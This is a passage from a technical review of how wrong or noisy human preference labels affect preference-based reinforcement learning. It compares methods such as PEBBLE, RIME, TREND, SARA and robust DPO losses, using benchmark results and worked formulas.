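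PEBBLE does worse in the same comparison on Quadruped, the four-legged robot. Standing still and upright earns the robot 500 points, half the maximum. At an error rate of 0.1, PEBBLE's agents averaged 292, so many of them can't have stayed upright for long.

Scores decline differently on each task. Walker's score falls steadily, Quadruped's drops mostly at the first increase in errors, and Button Press's holds up at 10% errors but collapses at 20%. Lost information alone doesn't explain the collapse. In theory, 10,000 labels with a 10% error rate carry as much information as 6,400 clean ones, and 10,000 with a 20% error rate carry as much as 3,600.

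*Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) tested PEBBLE on Button Press with clean labels and measured its performance over the whole of training, relative to an agent with the true reward. PEBBLE scored 0.66 with 10,000 labels and 0.37 with 2,500, so it kept more than half of its performance with a quarter of the labels. In Cheng and colleagues' test, PEBBLE kept about a fifth of its performance at an error rate of 0.2.

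Quadruped shows the same discrepancy. When Metcalf and colleagues cut the clean labels from 500 to 50, PEBBLE's score fell by a third, from 0.56 to 0.38. In the other study, an error rate of 0.1 halved the return, although by the rule it is equivalent to losing only 36% of the labels. The two studies measure performance differently, but on both tasks the wrong labels seem to have done more harm than the loss of information alone would explain.

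### Does one wrong label in ten ruin learning?

In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, 10% label errors sharply reduced PEBBLE's performance on one task in four. PEBBLE kept only 47% of its oracle score on Quadruped, but 85% on Walker and 93% on Button Press. Its score on Hammer barely changed, although it succeeded there so rarely with perfect labels that the score had little room to fall. Papers on noisy labels often open with the broader claim that a small share of errors is enough to ruin preference-based learning. Cheng and colleagues, for example, cite B-Pref as showing that a "mere 10%" of corrupted labels can dramatically degrade performance.

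Cao and colleagues report a far worse result on Button Press. Meta-Reward-Net succeeded 16.0% of the time with 10% errors and 2.3% with 15%, while PEBBLE succeeded 93% of the time with 10% errors in Cheng and colleagues' test. The two tests used different learners and trained them for different lengths of time. Cao and colleagues stopped after 500,000 steps, while collecting Cheng and colleagues' 10,000 labels at 50 per session takes a million. The number of labels probably differs too. Cao and colleagues don't state it for this test, but elsewhere in the paper they gave Meta-Reward-Net only 100 labels on Button Press. The 16% success rate may therefore be due as much to a small number of labels as to the errors.

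They also trained PEBBLE with a stochastic teacher on Button Press, and it reached 71.8% after 300,000 steps. The Stoc and Mistake tests used different learners and training lengths, so this result does not show that Stoc is milder than Mistake. The comparison agent, which reached 99.3%, trained on the true reward rather than an oracle's labels, so PEBBLE's shortfall includes whatever it would have lost with perfect labels.

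Errors at these rates do much less damage when the label budget is large. *LEMUR* (2026) describes a method for tasks with several objectives, in which each objective has its own teacher and reward model. On a two-objective version of Cheetah, the method still performed reasonably well with up to 15% of the labels flipped. By default it uses 3,900 labels per teacher, which at a 15% error rate are equivalent to about 1,900 clean ones. That is far more than the 260 labels per teacher that were enough for adequate behaviour on both objectives in a separate test.

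The Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues support the same conclusion. They had people label clips from nine games, and the labellers' error rates were between 5% and 10%. To measure the effect of such errors, they trained agents on expert demonstrations and the full schedule of 6,800 oracle labels, and had the program mislabel a share of the pairs. Error rates of 5% to 10% had only a minor effect in most games but did significant harm in Montezuma's Revenge.

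At 10% errors, 6,800 labels are equivalent to about 4,350 clean ones, which is still more than the 3,400 in the halved schedule. In several games, halving the schedule had made little difference. Montezuma's Revenge is one of the games where agents with demonstrations improved with more labels. Many of its comparisons are also ties, which leaves few informative labels to offset a wrong one. This explanation is incomplete, since Hero, Private Eye and Q\*bert also benefited from more labels.

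Ibarz and colleagues trained their reward model, like the 2017 version, on the assumption that 10% of answers are random. This probably explains little of its resilience to noise, since the same correction barely helped PEBBLE in B-Pref. However, Ibarz and colleagues did see temporary drops in Atari scores while the learned reward kept rising, especially when labels were noisy.

### How many more labels make up for the errors

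If the theory holds, keeping the same performance when the teacher's error rate rises from 10% to 20% would take 1.8 times as many labels. A further rise from 20% to 30% would multiply that number by another 2.25.

Cheng and colleagues came close to testing the rule directly. On three tasks, they doubled the budget by doubling the number of labels in every session, without changing the timing of the sessions. Under the rule, doubling the budget should slightly more than offset a rise in errors from 10% to 20%, but not quite offset a rise from 20% to 30%. In the table, the two columns of each comparison are next to each other, and the second row gives the value of the labels under the rule, as a share of the base budget.

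| Task and learner | ε = 0.1, base budget | ε = 0.2, doubled | ε = 0.2, base budget | ε = 0.3, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value by the rule | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Walker, PEBBLE | 749 | 656 | 490 | 431 |
| Walker, RIME | 909 | 894 | 806 | 741 |
| Quadruped, PEBBLE | 292 | 212 | 171 | 165 |
| Quadruped, RIME | 484 | 477 | 400 | 301 |
| Button Press, PEBBLE | 93% | 26% | 22% | 22% |
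| Button Press, RIME | 99.9% | 93% | 92% | 80% |

The rule holds fairly well for RIME. When errors rise from 10% to 20%, doubling the labels recovers almost all of the loss on Walker and Quadruped. On Button Press it recovers only about a sixth, though the loss there was less than 8 percentage points. When errors rise from 20% to 30%, doubling recovers most of the loss on all three tasks. For PEBBLE, doubling does not make up for the rise from 10% to 20% on any task, and on Button Press it recovers almost nothing. The rule seems to hold for PEBBLE from 20% to 30%, but on Quadruped and Button Press its scores at 20% are already so low that they cannot fall much further.

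On Hammer, Cheng and colleagues used 20,000 labels at 10% errors and 80,000 at 30%, both equivalent to exactly 12,800 clean labels under the rule. RIME succeeded 46.5% of the time with the smaller set and 58.5% with the larger one, a small difference compared with standard deviations above 40 points. With only 20,000 labels at 30% errors, it succeeded 1.8% of the time. PEBBLE did not benefit from the extra labels, succeeding 15.7% of the time with 20,000 labels at 30% errors and 8.6% with 80,000.

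The four-to-one exchange rate matters to anyone who pays for labels. A person would need 67 to 111 hours to answer 80,000 queries at three to five seconds each. By the rule, a labeller who could reduce errors from 30% to 10% by working more slowly could take up to four times as long over each answer without losing anything. Taking more care would help even more with PEBBLE, which makes poor use of extra noisy labels.

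### Where the exchange rate breaks down

Walker is the only task with results at many combinations of budget and error rate. The table sorts these results by how useful the labels should be.

| Labels | Error rate | Value in clean labels | RIME | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 400 | 555 | – |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 360 | 894 | 656 |
| 500 | 0.1 | 320 | 909 | 749 |
| 5,000 | 0.4 | 200 | 501 | – |
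| 500 | 0.2 | 180 | 806 | 490 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 160 | 741 | 431 |
| 10,000 | 0.45 | 100 | 313 | – |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 90 | 647 | – |
| 500 | 0.3 | 80 | 493 | 230 |
| 5,000 | 0.45 | 50 | 211 | – |
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 40 | 498 | – |
| 1,000 | 0.45 | 10 | 164 | – |

For error rates up to 0.35, the scores of both learners fall roughly in step with the value of the labels. Hu and colleagues' PEBBLE agents scored 205, 389 and 571 on Walker with 60, 100 and 150 clean labels from an oracle. By interpolation, PEBBLE's scores of 490, 431 and 230 in the table correspond to about 130, 110 and 65 clean labels, where the rule gives 180, 160 and 80. A noisy label was thus worth about 70% to 80% of the value the rule gives. The agreement is only rough, because the two studies may differ in their settings and the scores vary widely between runs, but it is closer than PEBBLE's results on Button Press would suggest.

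The rule fails when the error rate is near one half. According to the rule, 10,000 labels with 40% errors should be worth slightly more than 500 labels with 10% errors, but RIME scored 555 with the former and 909 with the latter. At the 40% error rate, increasing the number of labels from 1,000 to 10,000 raised its score by only 57 points. On Cheetah, the same increase at the same error rate raised the return from 247 to 393. Hu and colleagues' PEBBLE agents reached 521 on Cheetah with 100 clean labels.

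The problem seems to come from having many labels that are wrong almost as often as they are right. A large budget alone does not cause it, since RIME performed well with 80,000 labels on Hammer at an error rate of 0.3.

### Why practice falls short of theory

The factor (1 − 2ε)² applies when errors average out, but a neural network can memorise them instead. On Walker, each of the three networks in the reward model has more than 70,000 weights, while the learner has 500 to 10,000 labels. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier research showing that networks learn general patterns first and fit individual errors later, so the damage depends on when training stops.

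RIME is meant to prevent this by leaving out labels to which its reward model assigns a very low probability. But the reward model is trained on the same noisy labels. When 10% of them are wrong, it soon becomes good enough to recognise many of the errors. When 40% are wrong, it may discard right labels and keep wrong ones, and then learn from that selection. More labels don't help much if the model filters them badly. Cheng and colleagues describe this build-up of selection errors as a general weakness of such filters.

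Wrong labels also do damage that later labels can't easily undo. Cheng and colleagues observed that, when 30% of labels were wrong, the performance of PEBBLE's agents dropped sharply as they switched from exploring without labels to training on the learned reward. At this switch, PEBBLE keeps the policy but discards the Q-function, its estimate of future reward. The new Q-function is trained on a reward fitted to a few noisy labels, and it steers the policy away from what the agent learned while exploring. The agent must then use some of its remaining labels to recover.

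A reward model that learns from a fixed set of recordings avoids this, because its mistakes can't change the behaviour it sees next. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* tests such models with a teacher that scores each recorded run. The researchers swapped scores between runs, affecting between none and half of the data. The reward models' accuracy declined at different rates on different tasks, and their predictions of a run's total score generally worsened smoothly. On almost every measure, the best model outperformed a simpler model, which ignored earlier events and trained on clean data, until the error rate reached at least 0.3. Scores contain more information than comparisons, so the experiment can't show how much of PEBBLE's collapse on Button Press came from the interaction between reward and behaviour. It does show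 that reward models can tolerate many errors when that interaction is absent.

Query selection may add to the problem. Cheng and colleagues used disagreement to choose pairs for all their learners, and a wrong label can cause further queries about a comparison that was already settled. They did not measure how much of the budget these extra queries used.

### Methods that save labels when the labels are wrong

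SURF, RUNE and Meta-Reward-Net were all designed to learn more from each label than PEBBLE does, and with an oracle they often do. Cheng and colleagues tested them with the Mistake teacher at five error rates up to 0.3, with ten runs at each rate. The table shows averages over the five rates, with returns for the first three tasks and success rates for the others.

| Task | PEBBLE | SURF | RUNE | Meta-Reward-Net | RIME |
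|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 692 | 211 | 584 | 537 | 838 |
| Cheetah | 605 | 341 | 424 | 539 | 602 |
| Quadruped | 209 | 126 | 153 | 140 | 416 |
| Button Press | 50% | 43% | 27% | 43% | 86% |
| Sweep Into | 19% | 16% | 15% | 15% | 52% |
| Hammer | 26% | 11% | 12% | 6% | 42% |

On average, PEBBLE beat all three on every task, although some margins were small compared with the variation. Cheng and colleagues at least doubled the number of labels at error rates of 0.2 and above, so the averages make every method look more robust than it would at a fixed budget. They note that some of the three matched or beat PEBBLE when errors were few, but fell behind as errors became more common. They think pursuing efficiency makes a learner depend too heavily on label quality.

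This is plausible given how the methods work. SURF's extra labels come from the reward model, so training on them can reinforce the model's mistakes. Meta-Reward-Net ties the agent's estimates of future reward more closely to the labels, including the wrong ones. RUNE's exploration bonus depends on disagreement between reward models, and contradictory labels can sustain that disagreement after the agent has nothing more to learn from a state.

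Metcalf and colleagues found a smaller effect. They compared the same methods with four teachers (Oracle, Equal, Mistake with 10% errors, and Stoc) and averaged the results over tasks and budgets.

| | PEBBLE | SURF | RUNE | Meta-Reward-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle only | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| All four teachers | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

PEBBLE's average is higher in the second row, even though two of the added teachers give wrong labels, so the rows probably cover different tasks or budgets, and comparisons within a row are safer. With the oracle, SURF and Meta-Reward-Net clearly outperformed PEBBLE. With all four teachers, SURF was barely ahead of PEBBLE and Meta-Reward-Net was slightly behind. Two of the four teachers never prefer the worse clip, and Mistake's error rate was at the low end of the range that Cheng and colleagues tested. The two studies therefore agree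 on the direction of the effect and differ on its size about as much as their designs would suggest.

Metcalf and colleagues' method, REED, also saves labels but performed better. Its reward model first learns to predict the next state from the current state and action, using every step in the agent's stored experience. A single linear layer then converts what the model has learned into a reward that fits the labels. With 50 oracle labels on Walker, the two versions of REED scored 0.66 and 0.62, while PEBBLE scored 0.21. Over all four teachers, the better version averaged 0.68, compared with PEBBLE's 0.53. Metcalf and colleagues found the benefit especially large with Mistake and Stoc. The other version averaged only 0.47, because on the robot arm its network tended to learn the same description for every state.

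Unlike SURF and Meta-Reward-Net, REED gets its extra information from the physics of the simulation. The physics doesn't depend on the teacher, so wrong labels can't corrupt what the network learns from it.

The same may be true of the method that Cao and colleagues tested on Button Press. They start from a prior, a rough reward that exists before training, and use the labels only to learn a correction to it. The prior can be a simple formula such as the distance from the robot's hand to the button, a function written by a language model, or a reward learned from demonstrations. They limit the correction at each step to between −1 and 1. The table gives the success rates in percent.

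| Reward | Stochastic teacher | 10% mistakes | 15% mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 71.8 | 16.0 | 2.3 |
| Hand-written prior plus labels | 98.5 | 98.8 | 46.0 |
| Prior from a language model plus labels | 94.9 | 91.3 | 48.7 |
| Prior from demonstrations plus labels | 86.6 | 46.5 | 28.8 |

When 10% of the labels were wrong, agents almost always failed without the hand-written prior and almost always succeeded with it. The prior does not account for all of this success, since agents trained on a prior alone, in a separate test on robot-arm tasks, succeeded at most 60% of the time. With correct labels, the method learned the task even from a prior with its sign reversed, so reliable labels can override a bad prior.

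The success rate with the hand-written prior fell by more than half between 10% and 15% mistakes, a much steeper drop than the theory implies. By the rule, those five extra points of error reduce the labels' value by 23%. When Cao and colleagues cut the number of oracle labels by up to 90%, the success rate with the same prior stayed at 85% or more. But that test used PEBBLE as the underlying learner, while the test with mistakes used Meta-Reward-Net, which may be unusually sensitive to wrong labels.

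## Learning methods designed to tolerate wrong labels

In standard training, the labels that most contradict the model's predictions have the most influence, and once the model ranks most pairs correctly, many of these labels are wrong. Some methods reduce their influence, and others remove or reverse suspicious labels. Two methods from 2025 don't fit the reward to each label separately.

### Changing how strongly the model reacts

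The simplest change is to assume, as Christiano and colleagues do, that 10% of answers are random. If the Bradley-Terry formula gives a label the probability $p$, the learner uses $0.9p + 0.05$ instead. The loss on a single label then can't exceed 3.0, whereas the standard loss has no upper limit.

Label smoothing, which STAR uses to soften labels, changes the target instead of the prediction. Cheng and colleagues tested a version in which the target for the chosen segment is 0.95. They also tested two losses from general research on noisy labels. One is the absolute error, $1-p$. The other keeps only the first four terms of the series for the standard loss, $(1-p) + (1-p)^2/2 + (1-p)^3/3 + \dots$.

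Suppose the learned totals of two segments already differ by 5 in the right direction. The table shows how strongly one more label on this pair widens that gap (positive numbers) or narrows it (negative numbers).

| Loss | Right label | Wrong label | Average if 5% of labels are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.007 | −0.993 | −0.043 |
| 10% random answers | +0.006 | −0.107 | +0.001 |
| Label smoothing | −0.043 | −0.943 | −0.088 |
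| Absolute error | +0.007 | −0.007 | +0.006 |
| Four-term series | +0.007 | −0.026 | +0.005 |

With smoothing, a wrong label keeps 95% of its influence. Smoothing makes the model less confident about every pair, but it doesn't help the model tell right labels from wrong ones. If 30% of labels are wrong, the standard fit pulls every gap towards 0.85, and smoothing pulls it towards 0.75, so the gaps shrink by about a tenth and the ranking stays the same. This explains why smoothing "almost fails" in Cheng and colleagues' tests, where it left PEBBLE's scores about as low as before. In STAR, where the labels were all correct, smoothing helped because the problem was overconfidence.

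The other three losses reduce the influence of wrong labels, but only on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. At the start of training, the learned gap is near zero, so right and wrong labels have equally strong effects under every loss in the table. If the model has confidently learned the wrong order, these losses reduce the influence of the right labels instead. This may be why allowing for random errors brought only marginal gains in B-Pref.

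### Correcting for a known error rate

If the learner knows the error rate, it can cancel the effect of the errors on average. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derived a loss that does this for labels flipped with probability ε:

$$L_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(\text{label as given}) - \varepsilon\,L(\text{label reversed})}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The formula works because, on average, it gives the same loss as clean labels. Suppose the standard loss is $L_r$ on the right label and $L_w$ on the wrong one. The numerator is $(1-\varepsilon)L_r - \varepsilon L_w$ when the teacher gives the right label, which happens with probability 1 − ε, and $(1-\varepsilon)L_w - \varepsilon L_r$ otherwise. Averaging the two cases cancels the $L_w$ terms and leaves $(1-2\varepsilon)L_r$, which is then divided by 1 − 2ε to give $L_r$. Label smoothing combines the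 same two losses but adds the second instead of subtracting it.

The correction increases the effect of every label, right or wrong. In the example above, with ε = 0.05, a right label widens the gap by 0.062 and a wrong one narrows it by 1.049. The average change is +0.007, the same as for a clean label, but individual changes vary more, so the learner needs more labels. Under Chowdhury and colleagues' bound on the lost reward, getting the same guarantee as with clean labels requires 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, the same factor as for a simple average.

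The researchers tested the loss on a language model trained to write positive film reviews. A program that rates sentiment supplied the true reward, and they flipped the labels on 40% of the 10,000 training comparisons. By the rule, the 10,000 noisy labels were worth only 400 clean ones. The table shows the average true reward for two training methods. The method in the first row uses a separate reward model, as PEBBLE does. The method in the second is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

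| | Clean labels | Standard loss | Label smoothing | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reward model | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |

The same correction may work less well in PEBBLE. The subtracted term keeps pushing the gap in the direction of the given label, however well the model already fits it. For a pair that the teacher labels only once, the loss therefore falls without limit as the gap widens, even if the label is wrong. A flexible network can reduce its loss this way by memorising the errors. Chowdhury and colleagues' models had little chance to memorise them, because they were trained on each label fewer than two times on average. Cheng and colleagues' reward model for Walker was trained on its labels about 150 to 200 times.

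The learner also has to know ε. Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their proofs that it does, and suggest choosing the value by cross-validation in practice. With enough labels, fitting the random-answer model also gives the right reward if the teacher follows the Bradley-Terry formula apart from random answers at the assumed rate, because the model then describes the teacher exactly. This makes Chowdhury and colleagues' criticism of the model, that its average loss differs from the clean loss, less serious than it seems.

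### How RIME sorts labels

RIME, Cheng and colleagues' method, doesn't require the error rate. It looks for individual wrong labels, using a bound on how well the model can predict them. Suppose the loss on every right label is at most ρ. The model then gives each right answer a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$, and the opposite answer at most $1-e^{-\rho}$. The loss on a wrong label must therefore be at least

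$$-\ln(1-e^{-\rho}) \approx -\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2}$$

If ρ is 0.2, every wrong label has a loss of at least 1.7, so any label with a lower loss must be right. Cheng and colleagues state the bound for the Kullback-Leibler divergence between label and prediction, which equals the loss when the label is not a tie.

Since nobody knows which labels are right, the program sets ρ to the largest loss among the labels it trusted at the last update. It then adds a margin to the bound:

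$$\tau_{\text{lower}} = -\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2} + \beta_t\,s$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the losses. Labels on unfamiliar behaviour tend to make the losses more uneven, which raises the threshold and stops the program from rejecting them too quickly. The weight $\beta_t$ starts at 3 and falls to 1, so the filter becomes stricter as the reward model improves. (This weight is unrelated to the rationality constant.)

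At each update, the program sorts all stored labels:

1. It keeps a label whose loss is below $\tau_{\text{lower}}$.
2. It reverses a label whose loss is above 3 ln 10, or about 6.9. At that point the model gives the teacher's answer less than one chance in a thousand.
3. It leaves out the labels in between, but tests them again at the next update.

On Walker, the lower threshold settled at 0.972. The table applies it to four pairs for which the teacher chose segment B.

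| Learned total of A minus that of B | Probability of the teacher's answer | Loss | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | keeps the label |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.85 | keeps the label |
| 3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | drops the label |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 8.00 | trains on "A is better" |

The program keeps the second label even though the model slightly favours A, so the teacher can correct small mistakes in the reward. It can't learn from the third label unless other labels first bring the two totals closer together. If the model is wrong about the fourth pair, the program changes a correct label to a wrong one.

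The bound cleanly separates right labels from wrong ones only if ρ is below ln 2, or about 0.69. Above that value, a right label can have a higher loss than a wrong one. An untrained reward model gives both answers a probability of about one half, so nearly every label starts with a loss of about 0.69, and these losses do little to help the filter separate right labels from wrong ones.

Strict filtering from the start is therefore risky. Cheng and colleagues tested fixed lower thresholds on Walker with 1,000 labels, 30% of them wrong. A threshold of 0.5 gave a return of 98, compared with 431 for PEBBLE without a filter. That threshold keeps only labels to which the model already assigns a probability of at least 61%, so training mostly reinforces the model's first guesses. The best fixed threshold, 1.1, gave 468, and the moving threshold gave 741.

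### What each part of RIME adds

RIME also gives the reward model a warm start. The agent first explores without labels, as in PEBBLE, and during this phase RIME trains the reward model to predict the novelty reward. The learned reward therefore starts close to the one the agent has been following, so the agent can keep its Q-function as well as its policy. Cheng and colleagues also think the warm start makes the first round of filtering more accurate, but this is less obvious because novelty has no direct connection to the teacher's preferences.

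To measure how much each part contributed, they removed parts in turn and ran each version five times. The table shows the results with 30% errors, using 1,000 labels on Walker and 20,000 on Button Press.

| Version | Walker | Button Press |
|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 22% |
| Warm start only | 483 | 26% |
| Dropping and flipping, no warm start | 457 | 65% |
| Warm start and flipping | 492 | 35% |
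| Warm start and dropping | 693 | 51% |
| Full RIME | 741 | 80% |

On Walker, neither the warm start nor the filter helped much alone, but together they added 310 points. On Button Press, which had twenty times as many labels, most of the improvement came from the filter. On Walker with 500 labels and 10% errors, the filter without a warm start lowered the return from 749 to 688. Filtering seems to need either many labels or a good starting point.

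Cheng and colleagues also compared RIME with four other methods: the two alternative losses, label smoothing, and adaptive denoising training. Adaptive denoising training drops the labels with the highest loss, and the share it drops grows from zero to 30%. The researchers built all four into PEBBLE and again tested with 30% of the labels wrong. They list a PEBBLE score of 125 on Quadruped, which matches its result with half the labels, so the table gives its full-budget score instead.

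| Method | Walker (1,000 labels) | Quadruped (4,000) | Button Press (20,000) | Hammer (80,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 165 | 22% | 9% |
| Label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 28% | 4% |
| Absolute error | 453 | 246 | 71% | 18% |
| Four-term series | 548 | 234 | 36% | 20% |
| Adaptive denoising | 572 | 295 | 74% | 38% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80% | 59% |

RIME came first on every task, but adaptive denoising was close behind on Quadruped and Button Press. Adaptive denoising also beat RIME's filter without the warm start, which scored 457 on Walker and 65% on Button Press. RIME's lead may therefore come more from the warm start than from its thresholds. But adaptive denoising had an advantage in this comparison, because the largest share of labels it could drop was exactly the share that were wrong, while RIME used the same settings at every error rate. Scores also varied a lot between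 runs, with standard deviations of 139 to 247 on Walker for the three best methods.

### Reward models that choose labels for one another

A model that selects its own training labels can reinforce its own mistakes. *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses three reward networks that select labels for one another. In each batch, the first network selects the 60% of labels with the lowest loss to train the second. The second selects for the third, and the third for the first. The networks start from different weights and train on the labels in different orders, so that they make different mistakes.

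TREND also uses one to three expert demonstrations. The agent first learns to imitate them, which replaces PEBBLE's exploration phase. Later, a quarter to a half of the policy's training data still comes from the demonstrations. They keep the policy close to sensible behaviour when the reward is wrong and lead to more useful clips to compare, but they do not correct any labels.

Huang and colleagues tested TREND on three robot-arm tasks with 20% to 40% of the labels flipped, running each test five times. They do not give the total number of labels. With 40% flipped, TREND succeeded more than 80% of the time on all three tasks, using one demonstration for Button Press, two for Drawer Open and three for Hammer. PEBBLE and RIME did considerably worse with the same demonstrations.

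On Button Press with 40% of the labels wrong, PEBBLE failed completely. Letting the networks choose labels for one another raised the success rate to about 40%, and also adding one demonstration raised it to about 90%. Using a demonstration without the label selection avoided total failure but did not produce a good agent. On Hammer, networks that each chose their own labels did better than PEBBLE but worse than networks that chose for one another.

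The selection raised the share of correct labels on Hammer from 60% to about 80%. By the theoretical rule, a label at 20% errors is worth nine times as much as one at 40%, so keeping 60% of the labels would yield a set worth about five times as much as the original. The real gain is probably smaller, because the remaining errors are the ones that agree with what another network has already learned, so they are no longer random.

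Keeping 60% of the labels matched the share that were correct in the hardest test. When only 20% of the labels are wrong, keeping 60% discards at least a quarter of the correct ones. Huang and colleagues found that performance could drop when the share kept was too high or too low, and they recommend setting it to the estimated share of correct labels.

### Comparing behaviour with the preferred clips as a group

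*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) presents SARA, a method that puts the winning segment of every labelled pair in one set and the losing segment in another, rather than fitting individual comparisons. If a pair is tied, both segments go into both sets.

A neural network then turns each segment into a list of numbers. The program divides each set at random into two groups, and a second network summarises each group in a single list. Training makes the summaries of the two winning groups similar to each other and different from those of the losing groups. Because the program reshuffles the groups on every pass, the networks have to find features that most winners share. After training, the method summarises all the winners together, and the reward at each step is the similarity between the agent's recent behaviour and that summary.

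A wrong label puts the worse segment of a pair among the winners and the better one among the losers. In a set of hundreds, this should change the summary only slightly. The drawback is that SARA ignores which segments the teacher compared, so a mediocre segment that beat a terrible one counts the same as an excellent segment that beat a good one.

Rajaram and colleagues tested SARA on fixed recordings of simulated robots. They used 100 to 500 comparisons labelled by people, then flipped some of the labels. They mainly compared SARA with Preference Transformer, a reward model that reads whole segments and uses the Bradley-Terry fit. They tested Preference Transformer alone and with adaptive denoising. They also tested DPPO, which trains a policy without a reward model. The table averages the normalised scores over six sets of recordings, with eight runs on each.

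| Labels flipped | Preference Transformer | With adaptive denoising | DPPO | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77 | 75 | 70 | 78 |
| 10% | 77 | 74 | 68 | 78 |
| 20% | 67 | 71 | 55 | 78 |
| 40% | 61 | 64 | 52 | 71 |

SARA's average performance did not fall at error rates up to 20%. The Bradley-Terry model's performance did not fall at 10% either, which is further evidence that learners are less sensitive to errors when the learned reward can't change the behaviour they learn from next. SARA beat Preference Transformer in 16 of the 24 combinations of task and error rate. A statistical test gave p < 0.01, but it treated the 24 results as independent when they came from only six sets of recordings.

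These scores are a weak measure of the learned reward. Agents trained on the true reward averaged 76, no better than SARA or Preference Transformer with unflipped labels. On one kitchen task with 10% of labels wrong, Preference Transformer's reward correlated at −0.26 with the true reward, yet its agent scored 53, compared with 54 for the agent trained on the true reward. Offline training can evidently produce good behaviour from a bad reward when the recordings already contain good behaviour.

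The correlations are therefore more informative. SARA had the highest correlation in every test, though it was often still low. On one of the two Walker sets, it fell from 0.73 with unflipped labels to 0.56 at 20% errors and 0.32 at 40%. Preference Transformer's fell from 0.34 to 0.19 and then 0.04.

Rajaram and colleagues tested whether grouping matters by training a version of SARA that compares single segments and then fits a Bradley-Terry reward. On one set of Hopper recordings with 20% errors, this version scored 64 and SARA scored 83. On recordings with many expert runs, the two scored about the same. The researchers did not compare SARA with RIME, because SARA does not yet work with labels that arrive during training and RIME does not easily fit a fixed set of labels.

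### Discarding reward functions by vote

Another way to avoid the usual fit is to keep many candidate reward functions and discard those that disagree with the teacher's labels. If every label is right, the program can discard a candidate after one disagreement, but under that rule a single wrong label would permanently remove the true reward function.

In *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) judge candidate rewards on batches of ten labels. A candidate gets one vote for each label it agrees with. If the researchers allow for 20% errors, it needs at least eight votes to be kept. As long as no more than two labels in each batch are wrong, the true reward always gets at least eight votes, so the program never discards it.

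The program can't check every reward function that a neural network can represent, so it searches for 16 networks that pass a smoothed version of the vote, removes those that fail the exact vote, and replaces them with slightly altered copies of the rest. It queries the teacher only about pairs on which at least five of the 16 networks disagree with the others. To choose actions, the agent simulates many possible sequences and scores them with the average reward of the 16 networks, so it has no policy to train.

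Xie and colleagues compared batch cutting with a plain PEBBLE-style Bradley-Terry fit using the same planner. They list budgets of 500 labels with 0% errors and 800 with 20% errors on Cartpole (balancing a pole on a cart), 800 and 1,200 on Walker, and 1,000 and 1,500 on Humanoid, where a figure has to stand up. The table gives the average return over five runs, with the plain fit first and batch cutting second.

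| Task | True reward | No errors | 10% errors | 20% errors | 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 149 | 143 / 138 | 101 / 137 | 52 / 131 | 43 / 111 |
| Walker | 473 | 444 / 459 | 421 / 441 | 402 / 447 | 277 / 417 |
| Humanoid | 210 | 107 / 135 | 86 / 148 | 84 / 118 | 69 / 107 |

Without errors, the methods were roughly equal on Cartpole and Walker. With 30% errors, batch cutting kept 81% of its error-free score on Cartpole and 91% on Walker, while the plain fit kept 30% and 62%. Batch cutting also did better with 20% errors on three harder tasks, two with a robot hand and one with a four-legged robot that had to stand on its hind legs. Xie and colleagues did not test batch cutting against RIME or any other method for noisy labels.

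The guarantee is also unlikely to apply with the Mistake teacher. In these tests, the program flipped a chosen share of labels in each batch and allowed for exactly that share. The Mistake teacher flips each label independently, so the number of errors varies between batches. With an error rate of 20%, about 32% of batches of ten would contain more than two wrong labels. The chance of having no such batch would be below 1% after 12 batches, and the Walker test used 120. Allowing for more errors would help, but each batch would then rule out fewer candidates. On Walker, with a true error rate of 20%, allowing for 30% hardly changed performance, while allowing for none reduced it sharply.

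### Errors that the model can learn

Most of these methods depend on the wrong labels being unusual. RIME and TREND check each label using models trained on the same set of labels, so they can detect an error only if the correct labels have led the models to predict a different answer. Random flips are easier to detect because they contradict one another, while the correct labels fit a common pattern.

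Errors that follow a consistent pattern are harder to detect. Suppose a teacher prefers the faster of two clips even when the robot falls at the end of it. A reward model can learn this rule as easily as the correct one. The wrong labels then have a low loss and pass the filter, while correct labels on similar clips have a high loss. SARA would include falls among the features that preferred clips share, and in batch cutting, a reward function that favours speed over balance would win the vote. The corrected loss would not help either, because it assumes the same error rate on every pair.

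Nearly all the tests used random flips, but Huang and colleagues also tried labels from Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that can interpret images. It compared pictures of the robot arm and got 36.4% of the comparisons wrong on Drawer Open. An existing method that trained directly on these labels succeeded about 20% of the time, or 40% with one demonstration, while TREND succeeded about 90% of the time. On Hammer and Button Press, up to half of the model's labels were wrong, and both methods did poorly.

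## Errors that depend on the clips being compared

The Mistake teacher is equally likely to err on every pair, but a real labeller is far more likely to confuse two similar gaits than to prefer a fallen robot to a walking one. Mu, Luan and colleagues (*S-EPOA*, 2024) labelled 60 pairs of clips for each of several differences in return, on movement tasks they knew well. Their answers matched the true reward less often as the difference shrank. Mu, Hu and colleagues (*CLARIFY*, 2025) found the same pattern on Walker and two robot-arm tasks, where labellers were also more likely to skip close pairs as unclear.

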